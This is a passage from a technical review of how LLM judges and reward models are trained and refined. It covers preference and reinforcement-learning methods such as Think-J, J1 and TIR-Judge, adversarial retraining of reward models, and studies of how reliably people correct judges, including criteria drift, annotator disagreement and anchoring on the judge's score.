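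The critic improved accuracy on RewardBench. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, accuracy was 83.2% with the critic's pairs and 81.2% with sampled pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 83.3% and 81.7%. Like Con-J, Think-J adds the fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. Leaving out the fine-tuning loss lowered the Llama judge's accuracy by two points.

Some of Think-J's gain came from training on another model's explanations rather than on the judge's errors. Before the main stage, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on only 707 difficult cases with explanations by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. That alone raised the Llama judge from 68.8% to 76.5%, more than half of its eventual rise to 83.2%. The pairs for the main stage came from existing human preference data, either HelpSteer2 or HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices about which of two answers is more helpful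 or harmless.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning is now the most common way to train judges, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). In the basic version, a judgment earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Most projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each case, the judge writes a group of judgments, and GRPO compares each one with the rest of the group:

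Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Rᵢ is the reward of judgment i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. If two of eight judgments are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success affects training more than a common failure. If all eight judgments are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the case.

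Training then raises the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of judgment i under the current judge divided by its probability when it was generated. Training raises the ratio for good judgments and lowers it for bad ones, and clipping removes the incentive to change it greatly in one step. The last term penalises the judge for drifting from a reference model π₀. Because the judge keeps generating new judgments during training, GRPO trains it on its current errors, whereas DPO uses a batch collected beforehand.

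The online version of Think-J uses GRPO with a reward that combines correctness, a 0.5 penalty for a badly formatted verdict, and a term comparing how strongly the judge favoured one answer with the human label. It did slightly better than the DPO version, reaching 84.1% with the Llama judge and 85.3% with the small Qwen judge. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 9,832 training cases, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5% on RewardBench and from 68.3% to 79.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style.

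A simpler way to use the same human labels is to train a classifier that outputs only a score. The Llama classifier reached 83.9% with HelpSteer2, almost the same as Think-J, but the small Qwen classifier reached only 77.3%. Think-J had a clearer advantage when labels were unreliable. Huang and colleagues divided HH-RLHF into four groups by quality. Classifiers trained on the worst groups did worse than random guessing, while Think-J remained fairly stable.

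*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, used GRPO to train judges on 22,000 pairs of answers, again without human preference labels. In 17,000 pairs, the worse answer responded to an altered instruction, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. In the other 5,000, the worse answer was an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The larger judge, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, improved from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench. The RewardBench figure may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

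J1 also allows a direct comparison with DPO, because EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge, used two rounds of DPO on the same pairs. The 70B version of J1 scored 0.6 to 3.9 points higher than EvalPlanner on five of six tests and half a point lower on RewardBench.

A reward can also target one failure mode. To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the 8B judge only if it chose the right answer in both orders. On questions with checkable answers, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than a point. Training the judge to score each answer separately worked better. This judge ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of cases, while the pairwise judge got 43.9% of pairs right in both orders.

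Some errors come from tasks, such as counting, that language models do poorly by reasoning in words. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user wants a letter written in capitals that contains at least 40 Os. An untrained Qwen3-8B judge counted 23 Os in one answer and 20 in the other, decided that both had failed, and chose the wrong one. The paper's judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a short program to count the Os and got 58 and 60. It also found that the second answer contained lower-case letters, so it chose the first.

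Researchers at Google and Emory University trained TIR-Judge on about 26,000 cases, some with human preference labels and others with answers that a program could check. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 if the judge's output has the right format and its code runs without errors, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict receives 0. One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, combines reinforcement learning with rejection sampling. After an initial round of reinforcement learning, the judge assesses each case four times. The researchers keep a short, correct judgment for each case, fine-tune the original model on these, and begin reinforcement learning again.

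On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answer pairs whose correctness can be checked, TIR-Judge-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's score from 65.5% to 75.7% and Qwen3-4B's from 60.4% to 76.3%. Giving the untrained models the same code tool changed their scores by less than half a point, so they had to learn how to use it. Another version, first trained to imitate judgments by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower on this benchmark, at 73.0% for the 8B model and 71.3% for the 4B model.

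Work in 2026 has mostly refined the reward. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback* points out that a right-or-wrong reward, the dominant method, ignores any written explanation in the training data of why one answer is better. This reward also gives the same credit to every word of a judgment, including those where the judge picked the wrong criterion. *JudgePanel* (2026) compares judgments on each reward separately and then combines the results, because adding the rewards together first can give two judgments with different strengths the same total.

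High benchmark scores can also depend on practical details such as output length. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, a difficult test of factual and logical correctness. It scored 83.7% when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, because some judgments were cut off before the verdict. Its labels came from other models. The developers built it for Indian languages but had not compared its verdicts with human preferences in those languages.

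### What further rounds add

The table covers the methods with separate results for each round. "Start" is the judge's score just before the first round. All figures are percentages except the correlation.

| Method and training labels | Test | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Taught, synthetic | RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
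| Self-Taught, synthetic | HelpSteer2 (human ratings) | 65.5 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Self-Taught, synthetic | MT-Bench (human choices) | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| Self-Taught, human | RewardBench | 75.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Self-rationalisation, GPT-4 | RewardBench | 68 | 75 | 76 | – | – | – |
| Self-rationalisation, GPT-4 | Correlation with human scores | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | – | – | – |
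| Think-J with DPO, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | 76.5 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 83.2 | – | – |
| Think-J with DPO, HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 76.5 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 78.9 | – | – |

The first round of training usually brings a large gain, and later rounds bring small ones. Self-Taught Evaluators gained 8.5 points on RewardBench in the first round and 4.4 in the other four combined. Individual rounds sometimes made a judge worse. After its fourth round, the Self-Taught Evaluators judge agreed with people on MT-Bench slightly less often than it had before any training, and Think-J with HelpSteer2 lost part of its first-round gain in the second round.

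The exception is Think-J with HH-RLHF, which gained little in the first round and more in the second. The small gain in self-rationalisation's second round is weak evidence that improvement levels off, because that round used only a tenth as many cases as the first.

RewardBench scores may understate some later progress. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes them as close to saturation, meaning the best models have little left to gain. But J1 later reached 93.3% with a newer Llama model of the same size, so the 88.3% reached by Self-Taught Evaluators still left room for improvement.

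TIR-Judge-Zero also improved most in its first round of reinforcement learning and continued to improve over two further cycles. Rejection sampling without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains. Judges trained to evaluate answers about images likewise improved with more rounds. Extra rounds can help, but a developer needs held-out cases to tell when to stop. Xu and colleagues set aside 5% of their training prompts for this and kept the best version after each cycle.

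### Checkable answers and people's preferences

J1 offers the clearest comparison between the two kinds of task because it was tested on the PPE benchmark, which has a separate part for each. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs with checkable answers in areas such as maths and code. PPE Preference contains 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers.

| J1 judge | Correctness, before | Correctness, after | Preference, before | Preference, after |
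| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 54.7% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| 70B | 65.7% | 72.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The small judge improved by similar amounts on both parts, while the 70B judge gained 7.2 points on correctness and only 0.4 on preference. Training on pairs in which one answer is wrong or answers a different question may help a judge spot those failures, but do little to help it predict which of two sound answers people would prefer. Another possible explanation is that people's choices are hard to predict. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 76.5% on correctness but only 68.0% on preference, and the 70B judge was already close to that preference score before training.

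Over five rounds, Self-Taught Evaluators raised agreement with human judgments by only 1.1 points on MT-Bench but by 5.5 points on HelpSteer2, more than it gained on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Training on synthetic pairs can therefore improve agreement with human ratings on some data. Self-rationalisation raised the correlation with human scores by only 0.03 over two rounds, while accuracy on RewardBench rose by eight points.

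Gains were large on safety questions, which depend on a policy about what a model should refuse. On RewardBench's safety category, Self-Taught Evaluators gained 22 points without any safety instructions in its training data, and the Llama version of Think-J rose from 76.5% to 90.3%. But RewardBench tests one widely shared idea of safety, so a company with unusual rules can't assume that its judge would improve as much on them.

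Training for one kind of task can also make a judge worse at another. Xu and colleagues trained a version of TIR-Judge on the same data but without the code tool. This version did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and on following exact instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety. On RewardBench 2, where a judge has to pick the best of several answers, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1% on maths, compared with 74.9% for Claude Opus 4. On factual questions, where running code helps little, it scored 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Opus.

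*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a similar split in how consistent judges are. JudgeLRM-3B, a judge trained with reinforcement learning, was much more consistent than its base model on maths and safety, but less consistent on factuality and on whether an answer keeps to the question. Its overall inconsistency fell by only 3%. M-Prometheus-3B, another fine-tuned judge, became more consistent in all five areas tested, and its overall inconsistency fell by more than half. These differences are still relevant because new work, such as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), uses JudgeLRM, J1 and similar judges as baselines.

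### Searching for errors and retraining on them

The methods so far learn from whatever errors a judge happens to make on the training cases. Another approach is to search for new inputs on which it fails. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this for reward models, which give an answer a numerical score without any explanation. Their method, REFORM, has three steps:

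1. **Search.** A language model writes variants of good and bad answers, and the reward model's own scores steer it towards good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.
2. **Filter.** The researchers keep a variant only if the reward model ranks it wrongly, for example by placing a good variant below the original bad answer.
3. **Retrain.** They add the variants to the original data with the intended ranking and train a new reward model from scratch.

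The training loss is the usual one for reward models:

L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, and y₊ and y₋ are the better and worse answers. The loss falls as the better answer's score rises relative to the worse answer's.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM with Mistral 7B on two datasets of human preferences about harmful content, Anthropic's HH and BeaverTails. They searched for variants only of the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. This increased HH from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs and BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. A competing method that recombines existing answers needed about eight times the original data.

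The test answers were then altered in four ways: adding padding, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words and putting harmful words in capitals. On average, these changes reduced the retrained models' accuracy less than the originals', though capitals were an exception. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 examples, so these drops amount to about three and nine cases, too few to tell a real decline from chance.

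REFORM assumes that a variant is good because a model trained to write good answers produced it, even though the search pushes that model towards unusual text. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether variants kept their intended meaning, but retrained on them without human labels because of the cost. They suggest having people judge the variants before retraining, which would catch cases where the reward model was right and the assumed label was wrong.

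## Which judgments should people correct, and how reliable are the corrections?

Human labels are expensive, so developers usually ask people to correct only a small share of an evaluator's judgments. They often choose the cases on which the evaluator's answers vary. This finds many errors per label, but it misses any error that the evaluator makes every time. The corrections are also imperfect because people change their standards as they grade, disagree with one another, overlook mistakes, and move towards the evaluator's score when they see it first.

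### Cases that a judge labels inconsistently

JADE is a platform for testing whether chatbots give harmful answers. A test produces far more answers than people can read, so an LLM judge labels them. Zhang, Pan and Yang (2023), in *JADE*, describe a way to improve this judge's prompt with a small number of expert labels:

1. The judge labels every answer several times, using an initial prompt.
2. The system picks out the answers whose labels vary most.
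3. Trained experts label these answers.
4. A language model receives the expert-labelled answers as examples and rewrites the judge's prompt to bring it closer to the experts.
5. The cycle starts again with the new prompt.

JADE shows experts an answer because the judge's labels for it vary, whether or not anyone has overruled the judge before. It doesn't count corrections, and it gives the examples to the model that rewrites the prompt rather than straight to the judge. The survey by Gu and colleagues instead describes JADE as giving the judge the "most frequently corrected samples" as few-shot examples. That wording may come from JADE's third step, where Zhang and colleagues call the selected answers the ones that "require human correction the most".

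The JADE paper doesn't report how closely the resulting judge agrees with experts, how many times the judge labels each answer, or how many expert labels the method needs. The platform's published test results don't provide these figures either, because they are based on the majority vote of three human annotators. JADE therefore illustrates a way of choosing cases but provides no evidence that it works.

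### Adding variety to the selection

In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of choosing which cases to label. They developed their method at Samsung for a health-coaching chatbot that uses wearable data. Evaluating the chatbot had depended on scarce experts, so the method starts without any labels.

In each round, the method selects a batch of cases and people score them. The judge scores the same cases with its current prompt. A "Reflector" then looks for patterns in the differences between the judge's scores and all the human scores collected so far, and an "Updater" rewrites the prompt accordingly. The same language model serves as the judge, Reflector and Updater. The process ends when the labelling budget runs out.

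The method prefers cases with high uncertainty, which has two parts:

U(x) = Var_temp(x) + Var_rephrase(x)

The first term is the variance of the judge's scores for case x at four temperatures, settings that control how random a model's output is. The second is the variance of its scores across five paraphrases of the case. Paraphrasing can reveal that a judge's score depends on wording, even if the judge always gives the same score to the same text.

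Uncertainty alone might fill a batch with near-duplicates. To prevent this, the method sorts the cases into five clusters of similar texts and rewards batches that cover them evenly:

H(S) = −Σ P_c log P_c

Here P_c is the share of the batch S that comes from cluster c. A batch of ten with two cases from each cluster has a diversity of log 5, or about 1.61, while a batch from a single cluster has a diversity of 0. The method then gives each case a weight w_x between 0 and 1 so as to maximise

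λ Σ w_x U(x) + (1 − λ) H(S)

where λ sets the balance between uncertainty and diversity. Further conditions limit the size of the batch and require some cases from every cluster. People label the cases with the highest weights. (One line of the paper's pseudocode instead generates the uncertainty scores at random, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

Zhen and colleagues illustrate the method with a judge of hate speech. The judge's first prompt is only an instruction to estimate the likelihood that a text contains hate speech. From four unlabelled statements, the method selects two that present a stereotype as if it were an observation. People score them 0.70 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. From these scores, the Reflector derives the rule that implicit bias should count even when the speaker frames it as fact or opinion, and the Updater adds this rule to the prompt.

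The experiments used two datasets. SummEval has human scores from 1 to 5 for the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of machine-written summaries. Samsung's in-house dataset has scores from 0 to 3 for the accuracy, safety and personal relevance of coaching replies. The researchers used 60% of each dataset as a pool for labelling and 40% for testing. Over 15 rounds they labelled up to half of the pool, or one thirtieth per round. They measured mean squared error, which averages the squared differences, so large errors count more than in MAE.

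Zhen and colleagues report that their method greatly reduced the error within five rounds, after people had labelled about 16% of the pool. Random selection and a density-based rule for picking a representative subset needed 32% to 50% to reach similar accuracy. In a pool of 600 cases, that would mean about 100 labels instead of 190 to 300. The paper shows its gains as curves and doesn't give the number of labels. The curves converge in later rounds, so the method reaches a given accuracy sooner than random selection, but this advantage mostly disappears as people add more labels.

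In some experiments the error rose again in later rounds, however the researchers chose the cases. They attribute this to overfitting and recommend stopping after about five rounds. However, they split the data only into training and test sets and mention no separate cases for choosing when to stop. If they used the test results for this, their best figures are somewhat too favourable. Some of the improvement over the initial prompt may also come merely from correcting the score range, since the sample prompt for SummEval asks for a score between 0 and 5 but the human scale starts at 1. That would not affect the comparison with random selection. The researchers didn't test uncertainty and diversity separately, so it is unclear which of them reduced the number of labels needed.

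### Errors that a judge makes every time

Suppose a judge labels each answer five times as safe or unsafe, and let p be the share of "unsafe" labels. The variance is p(1 − p):

| Split of the five labels | Variance |
| --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5–0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |

Experts review 3–2 splits first and see a 5–0 result only when no other case is waiting, even if all five labels are wrong. For example, JADE defines an answer with harmful instructions as unsafe even if the chatbot adds a warning. A judge that treats the warning as making the answer safe would label it "safe" all five times, and no expert would see the mistake.

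The effect on a whole batch depends on how common such errors are. Here is an invented batch of 1,000 answers:

| Split | Answers | Wrong majority labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 800 | 100 |
| 4–1 | 120 | 24 |
| 3–2 | 80 | 32 |

With a budget of 80 expert labels, selection by uncertainty sends all the 3–2 cases to experts, who find 32 errors. A random sample of 80 would contain only about 12 errors, but about eight of those would be confident errors, the largest group, which selection by uncertainty misses entirely. More rounds won't find them unless a prompt change happens to make the judge's verdicts on these answers less consistent.

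Real judges make confident errors. For example, Norman and colleagues found position bias in judges whose verdicts hardly varied. Reversing the order of the answers exposes this bias, but repeating the same question doesn't. The uncertainty that a selection method measures therefore depends on what the method changes between runs.

Another option is to have a different model criticise the labels. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a system that uses a model's criticism of machine-written labels to decide which ones people should review. Criticism from a different model worked better than self-criticism, possibly because models favour their own output. But two models can make the same mistake. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking existing labels, therefore allows that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias. It updates the probabilities of both together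 as new judgments arrive.

People may also review only the cases that a judge has flagged as faulty. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on judges of AI agents, annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had reported at least one error. This saved a lot of work, because checking an unflagged run means evaluating it from scratch. However, the dataset can only show which criticisms were wrong, not what the judges missed in the unflagged runs. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used a similar approach to find mislabelled cases in two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. It worked well because the models rarely flagged a correct formula. The paper advises developers to check that this holds on a small calibration set before using the approach on new data.

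The main selection rules differ in what they require and in whether they can find a confident error:

| Rule | What it requires | Does it find confident errors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Several judgments of every case | No |
| Disagreement between models | Judgments from a second model | Yes, unless both models make the same error |
| Diversity | A way to group cases by content | Sometimes, if the chosen case from a group contains one |
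| Frequency of correction | Many earlier human corrections | Yes, where people have already reviewed similar cases |
| Random selection | Nothing | Yes, in proportion to how common they are |

The survey attributes to JADE a rule based on how often people make corrections. This rule suits a product whose users routinely overrule the judge, but it is of little use at the start, when nobody has corrected anything. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zhen and colleagues tested it.

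A developer can also combine rules. In the invented batch, using 60 labels on 3–2 cases and 20 on a random sample would find about 24 errors in the first group and three in the second. The random sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one confident error. If many of these errors have the same cause, such as the warning in the safety example, one or two may be enough to notice it. Developers need random held-out cases anyway to check whether refinement has worked.

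### Standards that change during grading

A selected case is useful only if the person labelling it knows the right label. The cases where an LLM judge is uncertain may also be the hardest for people, so selecting by uncertainty could produce less reliable corrections than selecting at random. People may not even have a fixed standard when they start labelling.

EvalGen is a tool for building automatic checks of a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. It then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these grades.

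In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen. Participants were asked to judge how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted the names of well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets, though they could change the task. They had up to 40 minutes, thought aloud as they worked, and had a short interview afterward.

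Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changes their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

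When a person's grading standards drift, even honest grades can become misleading corrections. One participant twice rejected an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A refinement method that used these grades would teach the judge a standard the participant no longer held.

People can also mean different things by the same written criterion. Several participants wanted no entities with hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the output to leave out Nike entirely, while another only wanted the hashtag symbol removed. EvalGen wrote the same check for both, which looked for the symbol and so matched only what the second person wanted.

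The study had only nine participants, and it shows that criteria drift occurs, but not how common it is or how many grades it changes. Most participants were judging a task they had just been given, so some of the drift may have come from getting to know the task. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, though a 40-minute session is too short to test this. They argue that people were adapting the criteria to the outputs they saw, and compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading more students' work.

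A separate test suggests that having people correct the criteria as well as the scores can help. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions and 84 summaries of medical conversations. On the product descriptions, EvalGen's checks, built with human-approved criteria and only 16 grades, caught 73% of the bad outputs, while those from a fully automatic method caught 49%. Both methods wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On the medical summaries, however, both caught 33% of the bad outputs.

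Later work has tried to handle drift. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea to distinguish improvements in the ideas from changes in the raters' standards. If someone raised their rating of the control idea from 5 to 6, the study subtracted one point from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. A developer could do something similar by having people regrade a few old cases in every refinement round. *RubricCraft* (2026) avoids the labour of human grading by drawing criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task, but this doesn't show which differences people care about.

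### Disagreement between annotators

Even people with stable standards may not share them. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated model-written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For comprehensiveness, their Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but works for more than two raters, was only 0.09. Three LLM judges agreed with each other far more, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The judges evidently shared a standard that differed from the humans' average. But because the annotators agreed so little, that average is a noisy reference, and even an excellent judge might not match it closely.

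Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a chatbot's response contained a specified violation. They agreed on 88.9% of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. An LLM judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71. The tasks are too different to show that the yes-or-no format caused the higher agreement, but precise criteria give people less room to differ.

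Asking people where an error is leaves more room for disagreement. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and the F1 between their markings ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, depending on summary length and how matches were counted. If a developer used one person's markings to correct a judge, the other person would reject many of the corrections.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also applied its consistency tests to human evaluators. It found their judgments so unstable that it calls human annotation an "unreliable gold standard" and recommends assessing evaluators by their logical consistency instead. Consistency is useful evidence, but it can't replace human labels when the aim is to match human standards. The LLM judges of legal reasoning were more consistent than the annotators but still didn't reflect the annotators' views.

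### Seeing the judge's score first

The easiest way to collect corrections is to show people a judge's score and ask whether it is right. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

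A judge's score is more persuasive than a number from a wheel because the score is often right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how LLM suggestions influence people's labels in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to assign themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to 200 quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

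| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its measured accuracy rose because the human labels had become more similar to them. The effect was almost the same for Llama 3.1 70B, whose F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its suggestions. Some conclusions about the conversations would also have changed. The unaided majority found 4 quotes about basing decisions on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

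The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. The share of failed attention checks didn't change significantly, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Schroeder and colleagues caution that the task was subjective and that specialists might resist suggestions better. The unaided labels aren't necessarily right, so the experiment measures how far the suggestions shifted people's labels, not how many mistakes people accepted.

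Specialists are affected too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and, two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI's estimates. A common measure of influence in such studies is the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Someone who moves from 30% to 40% after seeing an AI estimate of 50% has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. Earlier research put the average for advice in general at about 0.3. In a related statistical model of the pathologists' estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and time pressure increased it. Greater professional experience reduced reliance on the AI.

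The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, although about 7% of the time wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but when people correct a judge, their scores have to show where the judge is wrong. If people move halfway towards the judge's score, a judge that is 2 points off will appear to be only 1 point off.

There is also evidence that people remain alert when an AI marks errors for them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave professional translators texts in which a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The researchers added unmarked errors to some of the translations. Translators with AI markings found 71% of these planted errors, compared with 56% for those without. After a text with planted errors, they accepted 73% of the AI's markings instead of 84%.

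Other figures from the same experiment are less reassuring. Translators who saw AI markings scored the spoiled translation below the original in 76% of pairs, compared with 86% for those who didn't. Their final markings averaged 1.63 errors per passage, close to the AI's 1.51 and well above the 0.45 that translators marked unaided. Their scores were about five points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Zouhar and colleagues note that people rarely added errors where the AI had marked none, and take this as a sign that the AI missed little, but people would also add few errors if they were anchored to the AI's markings. The planted errors were also obvious, such as a sudden mention of squirrels in a sentence about a meeting, so noticing them doesn't show that people would notice a subtle mistake.

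### Errors that people miss

The clearest early evidence that reviewers overlook errors comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which tested CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family trained to find faults in answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than they did. The researchers attributed this mainly to people making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

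CriticGPT also examined answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless" for ChatGPT's training data. When it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second reviewers who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

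The difference between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Seeing the critique may also have anchored the reviewers. McAleese and colleagues found that the critics sometimes invented bugs. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model did by itself.

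More recent results also suggest that people and models miss different errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. Two of the models found one of these each, and the others found none. GPT-5 found three errors that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two. These numbers are very small, but they are a reason not to treat either a person's or a model's list of errors as complete.

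People also make mistakes when they check judges directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an LLM judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught more of the errors that reported a nonexistent problem (51%) than of those that left out a real one (40%). They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they recognised an error, so a system that learns only from revised ratings would miss some of the errors that people notice.

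Human errors can also end up in the data used to measure judges. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found many wrong labels in benchmarks for judges of answers about images and had to correct them by hand. If a judge makes the same error as its reference labels, the error is scored as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) explains that in medical imaging, when an AI and the reference label both miss a disease, a person who agrees with the AI is counted as correct and a person who spots the disease is counted as wrong.

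### Making corrections more reliable

The best-supported remedy is to collect people's scores before they see the judge's. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how much this can change the labels. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, annotators similarly corrected labels without seeing the outputs of the models under test. Agreement between people and a judge may be lower when people score blind. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated work without seeing an LLM judge's scores. The correlation between their average and the judge's scores was 0.58 for image generation, but only 0.17 and 0.16 for two writing tasks. The study had no group that saw the judge's scores, so it can't show how much blinding lowered the agreement.

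If the judge's assessment is hidden, a person may miss something useful in it. One compromise is to record the person's blind score, then reveal the judge's assessment and let the person revise. Keeping both scores lets a developer measure the judge against the blind score and use the revised one to look for errors the person first overlooked. None of these studies tested this procedure for refining an LLM evaluator.

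If a stronger model supplies the corrections instead of a person, it should also judge each case before it sees the evaluator's score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation.

Using several annotators reduces individual mistakes. If three people each mislabel 20% of cases independently, their majority is wrong with probability

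3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. But this calculation fails when people make the same mistakes. In the crowdworker experiment, the majority of five moved towards GPT-4's labels, and unanimous agreement with those labels became much more common. High agreement among people who have all seen the same suggestion is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Where annotators disagree for good reasons, a majority vote also hides the fact that more than one answer is defensible.

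Written reasons can reveal differences that are not visible in scores. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated LLM answers over three rounds sometimes gave the same score for different reasons. They also tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible. A developer who saw only the scores could mistake that preference for a standard the judge should learn. In the EvalGen study, the two participants who graded before choosing criteria liked being asked why an output was bad, and one of them discovered rules missing from the original prompt.

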